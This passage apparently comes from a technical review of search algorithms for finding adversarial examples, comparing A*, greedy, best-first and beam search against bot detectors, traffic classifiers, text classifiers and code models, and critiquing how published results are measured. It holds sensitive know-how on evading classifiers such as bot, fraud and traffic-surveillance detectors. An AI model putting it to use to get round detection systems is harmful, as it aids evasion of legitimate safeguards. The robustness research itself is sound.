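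The evidence that the weighted solutions were nearly optimal comes from running plain A* as well, because the formal guarantee for a weight of 5 gives no useful bound on paths this short. If weighted A* with $\lambda = 5$ returns a solution with five changes, the guarantee allows the minimum to be a single change, which is the least that any solution could need.

The choice of norm made a large difference to the heuristic. Every edge in this graph changes the same number of entries, so the team could measure edges in any of three norms without altering which solution was cheapest:

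| Norm | Cost of each edge | Average heuristic | Average heuristic, in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| $L_2$ | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Max | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

If a heuristic's value is always less than the cost of one edge, A* has to expand every input shallower than the solution, as uniform-cost search does, and can save work only in the last layer. With the $L_2$ and max norms, A* expanded somewhat fewer nodes than uniform-cost search but took about as long. Even the $L_1$ heuristic averaged only about the cost of one edge, so it is not surprising that plain A* saved a factor of 32 at best.

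The main runs probably used accumulated costs, because increasing $\lambda$ made the search much faster. If the program had added only the cost of the last edge, every score would have been $2 + \lambda h$, and changing $\lambda$ would not have changed the order of the nodes.

The random baseline's results are harder to explain. According to the paper, the baseline was A* with random numbers between 0 and 2 as the heuristic, and it returned solutions costing up to 11 times the minimum. With accumulated costs, an input $d$ changes deep would score between $2d$ and $2d + 2$. The search would then finish each depth before starting the next and return a cheapest solution. The baseline therefore probably didn't run as described, and its poor results are weak evidence for the value of the paper's heuristic.

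### Hill climbing without a guarantee

The team also ran A* keeping only one node on the frontier, which they call hill climbing. This is greedy search with a different score. In the basic attack, every solution it found had the minimum cost. For 75% confidence, some solutions had costs up to 1.2 times the minimum, about the same as weighted A* with $\lambda = 10$, and hill climbing was much faster than plain A*.

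This was an easy test for a greedy method because the model is linear, like the toy detector. Greedy search can still go wrong when a feature has to pass through an unhelpful bucket to reach a helpful one, but there are few chances for this in solutions of two or three changes. The result is little evidence of how greedy search would perform on models in which features interact.

### Models that are not linear

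For a non-linear model, the exact distance to the boundary is usually expensive to compute. Kulynych and colleagues approximated it by treating the model as linear around the current input:

$$h(x) \approx \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_*} .$$

This estimate can be larger than the true distance if the model gets steeper on the way to the boundary. For example, at $x = 1$ the function $f(x) = 9 - x^2$ has value 8 and a slope of size 2, so the estimate is $8/2 = 4$, but the boundary is at $x = 3$, only 2 away.

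On a support vector machine with a curved boundary, uniform-cost search confirmed that every solution A* had found was optimal. A* expanded far fewer nodes, but computing the slope at every node took so long that A* saved time only when the weight was above 2.

An attacker can avoid non-linear heuristics by attacking a linear model and trying the results on another model trained on the same data. The optimal evasions of the logistic regression also evaded two small neural networks 49% and 38% of the time, and the support vector machine and a set of gradient-boosted trees in nearly three-quarters of cases. Evasions with 75% confidence evaded all four models in at least 84% of cases. Optimal evasions tend to lie just past one model's boundary, where another model may classify them differently, so the attacker has to give up some optimality to get evasions that transfer.

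*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* applies A* to images to find a lower bound on the safe radius, alongside the upper bound from tree search. The heuristic relies on a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change. Suppose the confidence in each label changes by at most 1.5 per unit of distance. The gap between any two labels then shrinks by at most 3 per unit, so if the top label leads the runner-up by 0.6, the image is at least 0.2 away from any change of label.

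The score adds this estimate to the current image's distance from the original. This differs from adding up the costs along a path, and in some norms the score can overestimate the final image's distance from the original. In the $L_2$ norm, the point (1, 0) is 1 away from the origin and 1 away from (1, 1), for a total of 2, but (1, 1) is only 1.41 from the origin. The lower bound therefore seems to hold in the $L_1$ norm, where steps that move away from the original add up exactly, but not in the other norms.

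The search also considers only images on a grid. The paper proves that the nearest adversarial example on the grid is at most half a grid cell's diagonal further away than the nearest one anywhere. The theorem assumes a grid so fine that the label never changes within half a diagonal of any grid image. The regions within that distance of the grid images touch one another and cover the whole neighbourhood, so if the label is constant within each region, it is constant throughout the neighbourhood, apart from exact ties. Read literally, the theorem can be used to certify that a neighbourhood contains no adversarial example, but not to measure the distance to one that exists.

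### Hiding web traffic

Sometimes no admissible heuristic is available. In their experiment with encrypted web traffic, Kulynych and colleagues wanted to stop a classifier from recognising visits to censored websites. The classifier, a support vector machine with 97.8% accuracy, used the total numbers of incoming and outgoing packets and 100 points interpolated along the running total. Because of the interpolation, adding one dummy packet can move the feature vector by varying amounts, so an edge's cost doesn't translate simply into a distance.

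The team instead used the classifier's output as the heuristic, which required only querying the model. Hill climbing with this score hid every record, adding 12 packets and taking 0.8 seconds on average. Adding packets at random succeeded almost as often and took 0.3 seconds, but needed many more packets.

Existing defences against this kind of surveillance added as many as 3,000 packets, and all but one of them hid only 70 to 80% of the records. However, the search worked on complete recordings and could query the classifier it had to fool, while a defence that runs during a visit has no access to later packets. The results give an upper bound on the overhead of a successful defence. The paper calls this bound tight, but nobody knows how tight it is without a matching lower bound.

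### Best-first search on text

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) uses best-first search to replace words with synonyms. At each step, the search expands the text for which the model gives the correct label the lowest probability.

In their illustration, the best replacement at the first step lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60, and the second best lowers it to 0.65. Both adversarial examples in the graph are reached through the second-best text. Greedy search discards that text and fails, but best-first search keeps it on the frontier and returns to it once every other text there has a probability above 0.65.

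Each edge replaces a word of the original text, so every path to a given text makes the same number of changes. A visited list therefore can't cause the false failures described for depth-first search. With unlimited queries, the search would eventually test every text in the graph. But it doesn't look for the fewest changes, because the score ignores path length.

The main obstacle is the branching factor. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset have an average of 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so scoring every neighbour takes about 350 queries. Ivgi and Berant use what they call a factorized graph, which splits each change into two edges, one for choosing the position and one for choosing the new word. The program scores each position by inserting a random synonym and querying the model, then tries all the synonyms for the chosen position only. If $n$ words can change and each has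 $K$ synonyms, this reduces the number of queries per change from about $nK$ to about $n + K$, or from 350 to 101 for an average review.

With 2,000 queries, a search that never backtracks can therefore make nearly 20 changes instead of fewer than six. The rules allow changes to 10% of the words, or about 25 in an average review. The drawback is that a position with one effective synonym may look useless if the program tests a different one. But the position stays on the frontier, so the search can return to it.

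Ivgi and Berant compared their method, BFF, with three others on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. TextFooler, an earlier attack, scores the words once and then replaces them in that order. The genetic attack keeps a population of changed texts and recombines them. All the attacks used the same synonyms and had 2,000 queries per text. The table shows how many texts the models still classified correctly:

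| Attack | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 84.5% |
| Random sampling | 73.1% | 62.1% |
| TextFooler | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Genetic | 54.1% | 52.0% |
| BFF | 49.9% | 50.2% |

BFF was clearly stronger than TextFooler, but its lead over the genetic attack was small, especially on BoolQ. Backtracking is not the only difference between BFF and TextFooler, since BFF also rescores the positions after every change. In separate tests, removing backtracking lowered the success rate, particularly on BoolQ. Greedy search without the factorized graph did badly because it used up its queries on the neighbours of a few texts.

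When Ivgi and Berant attacked each review with both BFF and TextFooler, accuracy on IMDB fell to 41.2%, so TextFooler apparently succeeded on some reviews where BFF had failed. An average review has an estimated $2 \times 10^{64}$ permitted versions, so the guarantee that best-first search will eventually find an adversarial example is of little use after only 2,000 queries.

### Searching within a budget

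An attacker with a fixed budget doesn't need the cheapest solution, only one that is cheap enough. For attacks on tables of data, Kireev and colleagues therefore use a score that measures the gain in confidence per dollar:

$$\frac{f(t) - f(v)}{c(v, t)} ,$$

where $f$ is the model's confidence in the target label, $v$ is the current row, $t$ is its neighbour and $c$ is the cost of the change. Suppose a new payment card raises the confidence by 0.30 for \$20, and a new email domain raises it by 0.05 for \$0.20. The card gains 0.015 per dollar and the email domain 0.25, so the search changes the email domain first.

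They compared this score, gain per dollar, with three others. The first was a simpler version that divides the confidence itself, instead of its increase, by the cost. The second, Potential Search, divides the heuristic by the money left in the budget, so cost affects the score less while much of the budget remains. The third had the form of A*. On the payments dataset, gain per dollar had the highest success rate and the most successes per unit of time.

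The study didn't test A* with an admissible heuristic, so that result isn't evidence against it. The study's version used the model's confidence as the heuristic, which is a probability, not an estimate of the remaining cost in dollars. If a \$0.10 change of device would flip the label, a heuristic of 0.9 overestimates the remaining cost ninefold. The formula also adds only the cost of the latest edge, and the search kept only one node on the frontier. Each of these departures alone removes the guarantee.

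## How width, depth and query limits change success and running time

Few attacks on real models come with a guarantee, so researchers can only learn by experiment how much a wider beam, a longer path or a larger query budget helps. A fair experiment changes one of these and holds everything else fixed. Early work on text attacks rarely did this. It usually introduced a new search algorithm together with new rules about which words could replace which, so either could have caused a higher success rate.

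### The same rules for every search

Yoo and colleagues fixed this in 2020 by running every search under the same rules. They attacked two classifiers, BERT and an LSTM (an older recurrent network), on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short film reviews. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

Each word could change at most once, and its replacement had to be the same part of speech. The replacements came from one of three sources: a word's nearest neighbours among word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together), or one of two databases of word meanings, WordNet and HowNet. A filter rejected any text that had drifted too far from the original. These are the results for BERT on the film reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack:

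| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words ranked first | 17.8%, 28 | 55.6%, 40 | 53.6%, 58 |
| Greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 59.4%, 69 | 78.6%, 214 |
| Beam, width 4 | 21.4%, 95 | 64.6%, 170 | 80.6%, 392 |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 65.8%, 303 | 81.2%, 632 |
| Genetic algorithm | 21.8%, 516 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 80.0%, 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8%, 2,413 | 65.4%, 2,078 | 82.4%, 2,039 |

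The particle swarm, like the genetic algorithm, keeps a population of texts, here 60. It moves each text towards the best version of it found so far and towards the best text in the population.

Widening the beam raised the success rate far less than changing the source of replacements, which raised greedy search's success rate by 58 percentage points. Across all 15 combinations of model, dataset and source, increasing the width from 1 to 4 added 1.6 points on average, and increasing it from 4 to 8 added another 0.5. The largest total gain was 6.4 points. With word vectors, the gain on the film reviews was 1.2 points, or six reviews out of 500.

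Beam search with width 8 used 1.6 to 6.8 times as many queries as greedy search. The ratio stays below eight because the first round is the same at every width, so a text that needs only one change takes the same number of queries with either method.

Text length matters more for running time, especially if the search doesn't rank the words first. On the longer Yelp reviews with word vectors, ranking the words first fooled BERT 33% of the time with 187 queries. Greedy search fooled it 40% of the time with 810 queries, and beam search with a width of 8 fooled it 43% of the time with 5,546.

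The best search therefore depends on the query limit. When Yoo and colleagues limited queries on Yelp and film reviews, searches that rank words before replacing them did best at low limits, while greedy and beam search did better at higher ones. On SNLI, ranking often wasn't worth the queries it used, because the texts are short and an attacker can try the replacements directly.

### What happened to earlier rankings

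The genetic algorithm, a well-known attack from 2018, used more queries than the beam of width 8 in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS, a 2019 method that tries replacements for every word before deciding what order to change them in, used more queries than plain greedy search in eight combinations, and its success rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower on average.

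The particle swarm's success rate was on average 1.2 points higher than the wide beam's, but it needed about six times as many queries. Nearly all of the gain in success rate came from the Yelp reviews, which have more words to change and so more combinations to explore.

Yoo and colleagues attribute some earlier rankings of attacks to differences in the constraints applied to them. The paper that introduced TextFooler compared it with the genetic algorithm, although the two attacks filtered their texts with different tools. Another paper claimed to beat the genetic algorithm with a method that had no constraint on meaning. The original genetic and swarm programs also recombined texts without checking that the results still met the constraints, so Yoo and colleagues added that check.

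### Picking words without searching

Berger, Riezler and colleagues replied in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) that most of this searching was unnecessary. They attacked BERT on the same film reviews and SNLI pairs, using word vectors, and added some very simple methods. "Random" goes through the words in random order and tries one random permitted replacement for each, keeping it if it moves the model towards an error. "Farthest" always tries the least similar permitted word. A third method keeps sampling and may change the same word more than once.

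They ran every method twice, first with the rules on similarity and part of speech and then without them. In the second run, a word could become any of its 50 nearest neighbours. On film reviews:

| Method | With rules: success, queries | Without rules: success, queries | Without rules: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 100%, 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 100%, 2,504 | 8.9% |
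| Random | 11.5%, 5 | 68.3%, 12 | 50.6% |
| Farthest | 12.3%, 5 | 78.3%, 11 | 27.1% |
| Random, repeated | 17.3%, 15 | 98.7%, 16 | 37.5% |

The rules leave few texts to search. A replacement word's vector must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original's, and Berger and colleagues found that the average word in the vocabulary has only 0.72 neighbours that close. About 27% of words have any, and those have 2.63 on average. If the words in a 17-word review were typical, fewer than five could change, and the review would have roughly 400 permitted versions. The other rules reduce that number further. The particle swarm's 2,413 queries per success may therefore exceed the number of permitted texts.

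The searches also level off at nearly the same success rate, about 22%, which is probably close to the share of reviews that have any adversarial example under these rules.

Without the rules, the simple methods do well partly because they could change any number of words. Random replacement changed half of the words in a typical success and repeated sampling more than a third, compared with 9% for greedy search. Under a 10% limit, most of the successes from random replacement and repeated sampling would probably not count. Repeated sampling also has looser rules than the other methods, because it can change a word twice and so reach a neighbour of a neighbour.

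Berger and colleagues conclude that the rules are too strict and the models too easy to fool for this benchmark to distinguish between search methods. That seems right for word vectors, the only source of substitutes they tested. The HowNet results of Yoo and colleagues are a better test because HowNet offers more substitutes to choose from. On film reviews, greedy search beat the version that ranks words first, by 25 points with HowNet and about 3 points with word vectors.

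### Why more changes usually help more than a wider beam

A search's success rate is the product of two shares:

$$\text{success rate} = P \times C .$$

$P$ is the share of inputs that have at least one adversarial example within the rules. $C$ is the share of those inputs for which the search finds one. Allowing more changes, or more replacements for each word, enlarges the set of permitted inputs and can raise $P$. A wider beam or a larger query budget lets the search examine more of the same set, which can raise $C$, but the success rate cannot exceed $P$.

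Suppose a text has 20 words, each with one possible replacement, and every changed text has an independent 0.5% chance of fooling the model. There are 20 texts one change away, 190 two changes away and 1,140 three changes away. Suppose also that the scores are useless, so the search keeps texts at random.

Greedy search tests 20 texts in the first round, 19 new ones in the second and 18 in the third. A beam of width 5 tests 20 in the first round and 85 in the second, because ten of the 95 pairs it generates are duplicates. In the third round it tests up to 90. The chance of finding an adversarial example is then:

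| Changes allowed | Greedy | Beam, width 5 | Every permitted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 3 | 25% | up to 62% | 99.9% |

When only one change is allowed, width makes no difference because every search tests all 20 texts. With two or three changes, no width can raise success above the last column, but allowing one more change raises that limit a great deal. Useful scores bring the other columns closer to the limit. If the scores always led to a solution, greedy search would match exhaustive search, and width would add nothing. The small gains from width in the text benchmark suggest that the model's confidence is a fairly good guide there, or that there are few texts to miss.

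A second change made an even bigger difference to Si and Zhang's attacks on tools that infer programs. On the public tasks with three examples, the attacks went from almost never succeeding to always succeeding.

### Depth without new inputs

A larger depth limit doesn't always permit more transformed inputs. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), the main attack renames one variable. A single edge in the search graph can give the variable any available name, so every permitted program is one change from the original. At each step, the attack follows the gradient to a new name, then recalculates the gradient for that name. A deeper search has more attempts to find a name that fools the model, but the final program still differs from the original by at most one name.

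The paper attacked three neural networks for code with different settings:

| Model | Width | Depth | Programs tested, at most | Success, any wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 2 | 2 | 6 | 94% |
| GGNN | 1 | 3 | 3 | 42% |
| GNN-FiLM | not stated | 10 | 10 if the width was 1 | 16% |

The deepest search had the lowest success rate, but this doesn't show whether depth helps, because the models attacked have different tasks. code2vec picks a method's name from about 200,000 possibilities, while the other two models pick a variable from two to five candidates. The paper plausibly says that more width and depth can improve an attack, but it reports only one setting per model.

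For code2vec, a better comparison is between choosing names at random and choosing them by gradient. Random names fooled the model 66% of the time with the same number of attempts. Choosing by gradient raised that rate by 28 points without increasing width, depth or the number of programs tested.

### One change against five

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) uses attacks whose edits accumulate. There are eight kinds of edit that preserve a program's behaviour, such as adding dead code, inserting a print statement or wrapping the program in an error handler. Most edits leave a blank for a name or text, which the attack fills at random or using gradients.

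The models under attack predict a method's name from its code. The paper reports their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, instead of a success rate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Averaged over two kinds of model and four datasets of Java and Python code, the scores of normally trained models were:

| | Blanks filled at random | Blanks filled by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One change | 26.8 | 21.0 |
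| Five changes | 21.1 | 13.7 |

The average score without an attack was 36.4. Five changes with random names lowered the score about as much as one change with a well-chosen name. In all eight pairings of model and dataset, the first change made with the gradient lowered the score more than the next four combined.

The comparison probably understates how much the extra changes help. With one change, the attack tried all eight kinds of edit. With five, it tried only ten randomly chosen sequences out of a possible $8^5 = 32{,}768$.

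In the paper's timings for one of the two models, ten sequences for each of 20,000 programs took 10 minutes to generate, 120 minutes to fill in and 60 minutes to evaluate. At that rate, all 32,768 sequences for each program would take about 432 days.

To see how much the small sample mattered, the team tried larger ones on a single model and dataset:

| Sequences tried per program | F1 score |
|---|---|
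| 10 | 29.7 |
| 20 | 28.5 |
| 30 | 27.9 |
| 40 | 27.6 |
| 50 | 27.4 |

Each extra ten sequences strengthened the attack less than the ten before, and the paper concludes that the attack's strength levels off quickly. This is good evidence that 60 random sequences would do little better than 50, but weaker evidence about how strong the best sequence is, since 50 is only 0.15% of the total. If one sequence in 1,000 were much more damaging than the rest, a sample of 50 would include one only about 5% of the time. The test also used a model that the team had trained to resist these attacks, so the attack's strength may level off differently on ordinary models.

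### Beam size and branching factor in a 2025 attack

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used much wider beams in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. They extended the 2023 attack BeamAttack and tested it on five tasks, including spotting propaganda, rumours and false claims. For each word, a language model suggests replacements that fit the context, and the number of suggestions is the branching factor. The attack may also delete the word or leave it alone. The classifiers were a recurrent network, BERT, and an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT.

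The attack succeeded on 97% of texts overall. The abstract gives a figure of "over 99%", but success on rumours was only 80% against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa. However, human judges found that only 7% of the changed texts they saw kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In one sentence about a band, "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants".

The judges saw only texts from the fact-checking task, nearly all of them aimed at RoBERTa. Most of these attacks would not count as successes if the text had to keep its meaning. Yet the automatic similarity measure gave this combination of task and model 0.84 out of 1, one of the attack's better scores, so it is a poor substitute for human judgement here.

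In one experiment, the team raised the beam size and the branching factor together, on 30 propaganda passages and the RoBERTa classifier:

| Beam size and branching factor | Success | Similarity of meaning | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 0.58 | 531 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.56 | 1,334 |
| 40 | 100% | 0.60 | 3,657 |
| 60 | 100% | 0.61 | 7,152 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.63 | 16,500 |

Going from 10 to 20 made the attack succeed on two more passages. After that, the success rate could not rise any further, and the extra queries produced slightly better texts. The search collects several adversarial examples, ten in this experiment, and returns the one closest in meaning to the original, so a larger search has more to choose from.

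Fazla and colleagues attribute the improvement to beam size. But the branching factor rose too, and each extra suggestion adds new permitted texts, so this experiment mixes a larger set with a better search of it. A second experiment, apparently on the same 30 passages, kept the beam size at 40 and changed only the branching factor. Combining the two gives pairs of runs that differ only in beam size. The quality score below is the paper's overall measure, which combines success, similarity of meaning and similarity of spelling:

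| Branching factor | Narrower beam: quality, queries | Wider beam: quality, queries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | size 30: 0.49, 2,452 | size 40: 0.49, 3,033 |
| 50 | size 40: 0.51, 4,476 | size 50: 0.52, 5,308 |
| 60 | size 40: 0.52, 4,836 | size 60: 0.53, 7,152 |
| 70 | size 40: 0.53, 5,800 | size 70: 0.53, 9,280 |

The wider beam used 19 to 60% more queries but improved quality by at most about 0.01. With a beam width of 40, raising the branching factor from 30 to 70 improved quality from 0.49 to 0.53. On this small sample, most of the benefit seems to have come from having more replacements to choose from.

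Ranking the words can also take many queries. The team compared the usual method, which masks each word in turn, with LIME, a tool that estimates each word's influence by running the classifier on hundreds of altered copies of the text. For fact-checking against RoBERTa, LIME raised the average from 112 queries to 557 and left the quality score unchanged at 0.81. For rumours against BERT, it nearly tripled the queries, and success fell from 90% to 70%. LIME helped on some other tasks, such as fact-checking against BERT.

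### Averages that mislead

One of the two highest query counts in the 2025 study, about 37,600 per text, comes from a test on only 20 rumour threads, where a few long threads can dominate the average. On the full set of rumours, the same settings averaged 15,458 queries per text, and the success rate was 87%, compared with 95% in the smaller test.

Queries also don't convert neatly into seconds. Against RoBERTa, the attack used 10,287 queries per propaganda passage and took 72 seconds, while news articles took 4,597 queries and 144 seconds. The articles are about 14 times as long, so each query takes longer. (The paper's time for rumours against RoBERTa is identical to its time for propaganda, down to the last decimal, so one of them is almost certainly a copying error.)

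Averages over successful attacks are harder to interpret, because they leave out the work done in failed attacks. Suppose a search succeeds on 20 of 100 texts after 35 queries each and gives up on the other 80 after 60 queries each. The reported average is 35 queries, but the search made 5,500 queries in all, or 275 for every adversarial example it found.

Suppose a wider search solves those 20 texts with the same number of queries and also solves ten harder ones with 200 queries each. Its average is 90 queries per solved text, so it looks far less efficient, although it did no worse on the original 20. Average path lengths have the same problem. Raising the limit from one change to two can only increase the average, because every new success needed two changes.

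Comparing how many words each search method changes can be misleading when the methods succeed on different texts. This seems to have happened in Berger and colleagues' results for film reviews. With the rules in place, greedy search changed 9.6% of the words and the beam of width 8 changed 10.1%, but each figure apparently covers only that method's own successes. Without the rules, both methods solved every review, and the beam changed slightly fewer words. Yoo and colleagues compared only texts that every search had solved, and there the beam searches changed the smallest share of words.

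Published figures for the same attack on the same data can differ. For the genetic algorithm on film reviews with word vectors, Yoo and colleagues report 21.8% success with 516 queries, while Berger and colleagues list 19.4% with 2,659. Neither paper explains the difference.

Success rates are also hard to compare when the limits differ, as they did in URET's mortgage tests. A fair comparison would run both searches on the same inputs with the same permitted changes, count the queries used in failed attempts, and plot success against the number of queries. Yoo and colleagues plotted such curves in 2020 and found that the method with the highest success rate changes as the query limit grows, which a single average would not show.

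## What a search result says about a model's robustness, and its use in training

### Success, failure and exhaustion

Finding an adversarial example proves that the model errs on an input the rules allow, and the path to it gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial cost. In the four-name graph, depth-first search got from lfjx to ajx in three changes, so the toy detector can be fooled within three changes, but the minimum is two.

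The usual measure for a whole test set is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within the limits. Each successful attack on another input lowers the estimate, so a search gives only an upper bound, as Ivgi and Berant point out. Adding TextFooler to their best-first search lowered the estimated robust accuracy of a film-review classifier from 49.9% to 41.2%, which is still an upper bound.

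A search that fails before checking every permitted input proves only that the inputs it tested are not adversarial. With the detector that looks for "box", greedy search from lfjx usually fails, although lbox is two edits away. In Eykholt and colleagues' domain-name tests, random ranking succeeded 23% of the time and brute force 85%, so random ranking alone would have missed adversarial examples for at least 62% of the names.

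Even when random sampling finds no adversarial examples, it gives evidence about how common they are. If 1,000 permitted versions drawn uniformly at random all keep their label, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the permitted versions are adversarial. But an average IMDB review has an estimated $2 \times 10^{64}$ permitted versions, so more than $10^{61}$ of them could still fool the model.

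A search can also fail because its score is misleading. Eykholt and colleagues recall that early defences for image classifiers looked strong because they hid the gradient that attacks relied on, and that later attacks succeeded by approximating the gradient. Similarly, a greedy search could fail against a model whose confidence barely changes until the label flips, even if the model is no more robust.

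A search proves robustness if it checks every input within the limit and none fools the model. Among the 320 names one edit away from lfjx, the toy detector's lowest confidence is 60%, so no single edit to lfjx fools it. This proof covers only that name, that set of edits and that limit, so it doesn't cover two edits to lfjx or a single edit to lajx.

Testers sometimes stop a search shortly before it could prove that an input has no adversarial example within the path-length limit. URET's beam search found no adversarial example for 42% of the mortgage applications it tried against the gradient-boosted trees. About 75 more queries for each of these would have shown which ones had none within two changes.

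Searching every sequence of transformations is often infeasible for programs. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* proves that finding the most damaging sequence is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The proof builds a program that stores the states of several simple machines, and a transformation that feeds the same letter to all of them. The loss is 1 only if every machine accepts, so maximising it means finding a string that they all accept, a problem already known to be hard. However, the proof needs sequences of up to $n^m$ steps, where $m$ is the number of machines and $n$ the number of states in the largest, so it has little bearing on searches limited to five changes. The obstacle in those searches is the time needed to fill in and test 32,768 sequences per program.

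### Continuous distance and graph cost

The choice of measure can change how robust a model appears. For each Twitter bot, Kulynych and colleagues used A* to find the minimal cost in the transformation graph, then compared it with the $L_1$ distance to the decision boundary in continuous space. The graph cost was up to 26 times the distance when the attacker only had to change the label, and up to 486 times when the model had to be 75% confident that the account was human. They conclude that the continuous measure is far too pessimistic because it allows changes that no attacker can make.

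One reason for the gap is that the attacker can't make a fraction of a change. Suppose an account has $f = 0.05$ and the model's largest weight is 0.65. Its distance from the boundary is $0.05/0.65 = 0.077$, but the smallest change the graph allows is 2, which is 26 times as large. The continuous measure also lets the attacker put the whole change into the entry with the largest weight, even if this gives a value of 1.4 to an entry that can only be 0 or 1, and skip buckets that a path in the graph must pass through.

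The largest ratios come from accounts very close to the boundary, so they don't describe a typical bot. Changing an account's label took 2.2 transformations on average, with an average path cost of 4.4, while the continuous estimate averaged 2.18. The typical gap is therefore probably closer to a factor of two.

The ratio of 486 may also be based on two different goals. The paper's distance formula is for the 50% boundary. An account that the model barely labels as a bot is almost on that boundary but may need many changes to reach 75% confidence. A ratio of 486 would be hard to explain if the team had measured the distance to the 75% boundary instead. For an account that needs ten changes, at a cost of 20, that ratio would imply a distance of 0.04. But $f$ has to fall by at least 1.10 to reach the 75% boundary, so one weight would have to be about 27, which seems far too large for this model.

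The continuous distance is still a useful lower bound, since an attacker whose budget is smaller than that distance cannot evade the model by any path in the graph.

### When the graph leaves out a real change

A graph can make a model look robust simply because it omits changes that an attacker can make. Suppose a tester allows only insertions and deletions in domain names. Two of these lower the toy detector's score for lfjx by at most 1.96, but the score has to fall by 2.20 to evade detection. An exhaustive search would therefore seem to prove that lfjx withstands two changes, even though two replacements produce laja, which fools the detector.

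The choice of edges also mattered in the Twitter experiments, where 30% of the accounts could not evade the model at any price if the attacker could only buy tweets, replies, likes and retweets. An attacker who can also delete tweets or change apps may be able to evade the same model from some of those accounts.

The best reply is to use two graphs. The smaller one, $G_{\text{small}}$, contains only changes that attackers can certainly make. The larger one, $G_{\text{large}}$, also includes every change that they might be able to make, at the lowest plausible cost. Adding edges or lowering their costs can never raise the minimal cost, so the true value lies between the two:

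$$C_{\text{large}} \le C_{\text{true}} \le C_{\text{small}} .$$

A success in the smaller graph is then a real weakness, and exhausting the larger one without success gives real assurance. But the larger graph can't include changes nobody has thought of, and it may be too big to exhaust. The objection therefore rules out any unqualified claim that a model is robust, but not the narrower claim that it is robust to a published list of changes, which others can check and extend.

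### Whether found examples still mean the same

A successful attack shows a model error only if the correct answer hasn't changed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tested this for two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and the genetic algorithm. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of at least 4 as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70. In one film review, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike". In 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original.

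The team then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. It raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required nearly identical sentence vectors, and rejected new grammatical errors. On the three datasets that people rated, the average scores for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter rules |
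|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

A weak search probably doesn't explain the low success rates. On the short film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded only 12.0% of the time under the same rules, despite using more than 160 times as many queries. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the strict similarity rule also rejects some good synonyms, so this conclusion, like any based on a graph with missing edges, may overstate robustness.

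Keeping the meaning is not quite the same as keeping the correct answer. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning, but it can change the answer if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. Ivgi and Berant therefore tested the answer directly. They asked 25 graduate students to do the models' tasks on original texts, on random versions from the permitted set, and on versions that best-first search had found:

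| Texts | IMDB | BoolQ | SST-2 (film-review sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| Random version | 98.0% | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Found by search | 96.0% | 83.5% | 94.4% |

The students did worse on the texts found by the search than on the random versions, most clearly on BoolQ, although both came from the same permitted set. The samples had only 50 to 100 texts per dataset, but the pattern makes sense because a search selects texts that change the model's answer, and one way to do that is to change the correct answer. Checking random edges can therefore overestimate the validity of the examples a search will find in the graph.

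Recent attacks still often change a text's meaning. When people judged examples from the 2025 version of BeamAttack, only 7% had kept their meaning. Fazla and colleagues suggest this happened because a language model proposed words that fit the context, which can include antonyms, and that deleting words probably produced much of the nonsensical text. In *LBA* (2026), which studies attacks that use only the model's predicted label, GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the original film reviews correctly. For reviews altered by five different attacks, its score for preserved meaning, apparently the share it still classified correctly, was only 61 to 66%. However, the changes may also have made GPT-4o misclassify some reviews that still meant the same to a person.

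### Training on objects and on feature vectors

Adversarial training uses a search to create examples with their correct labels, so that the model learns to classify them. If $R_k(x)$ is the set of inputs within $k$ changes of $x$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in R_k(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right] .$$

In adversarial training, the search estimates the inner maximum, which is the model's highest loss over the allowed inputs. If the search misses the worst input, training corrects a lesser weakness and may leave the worst one in place.

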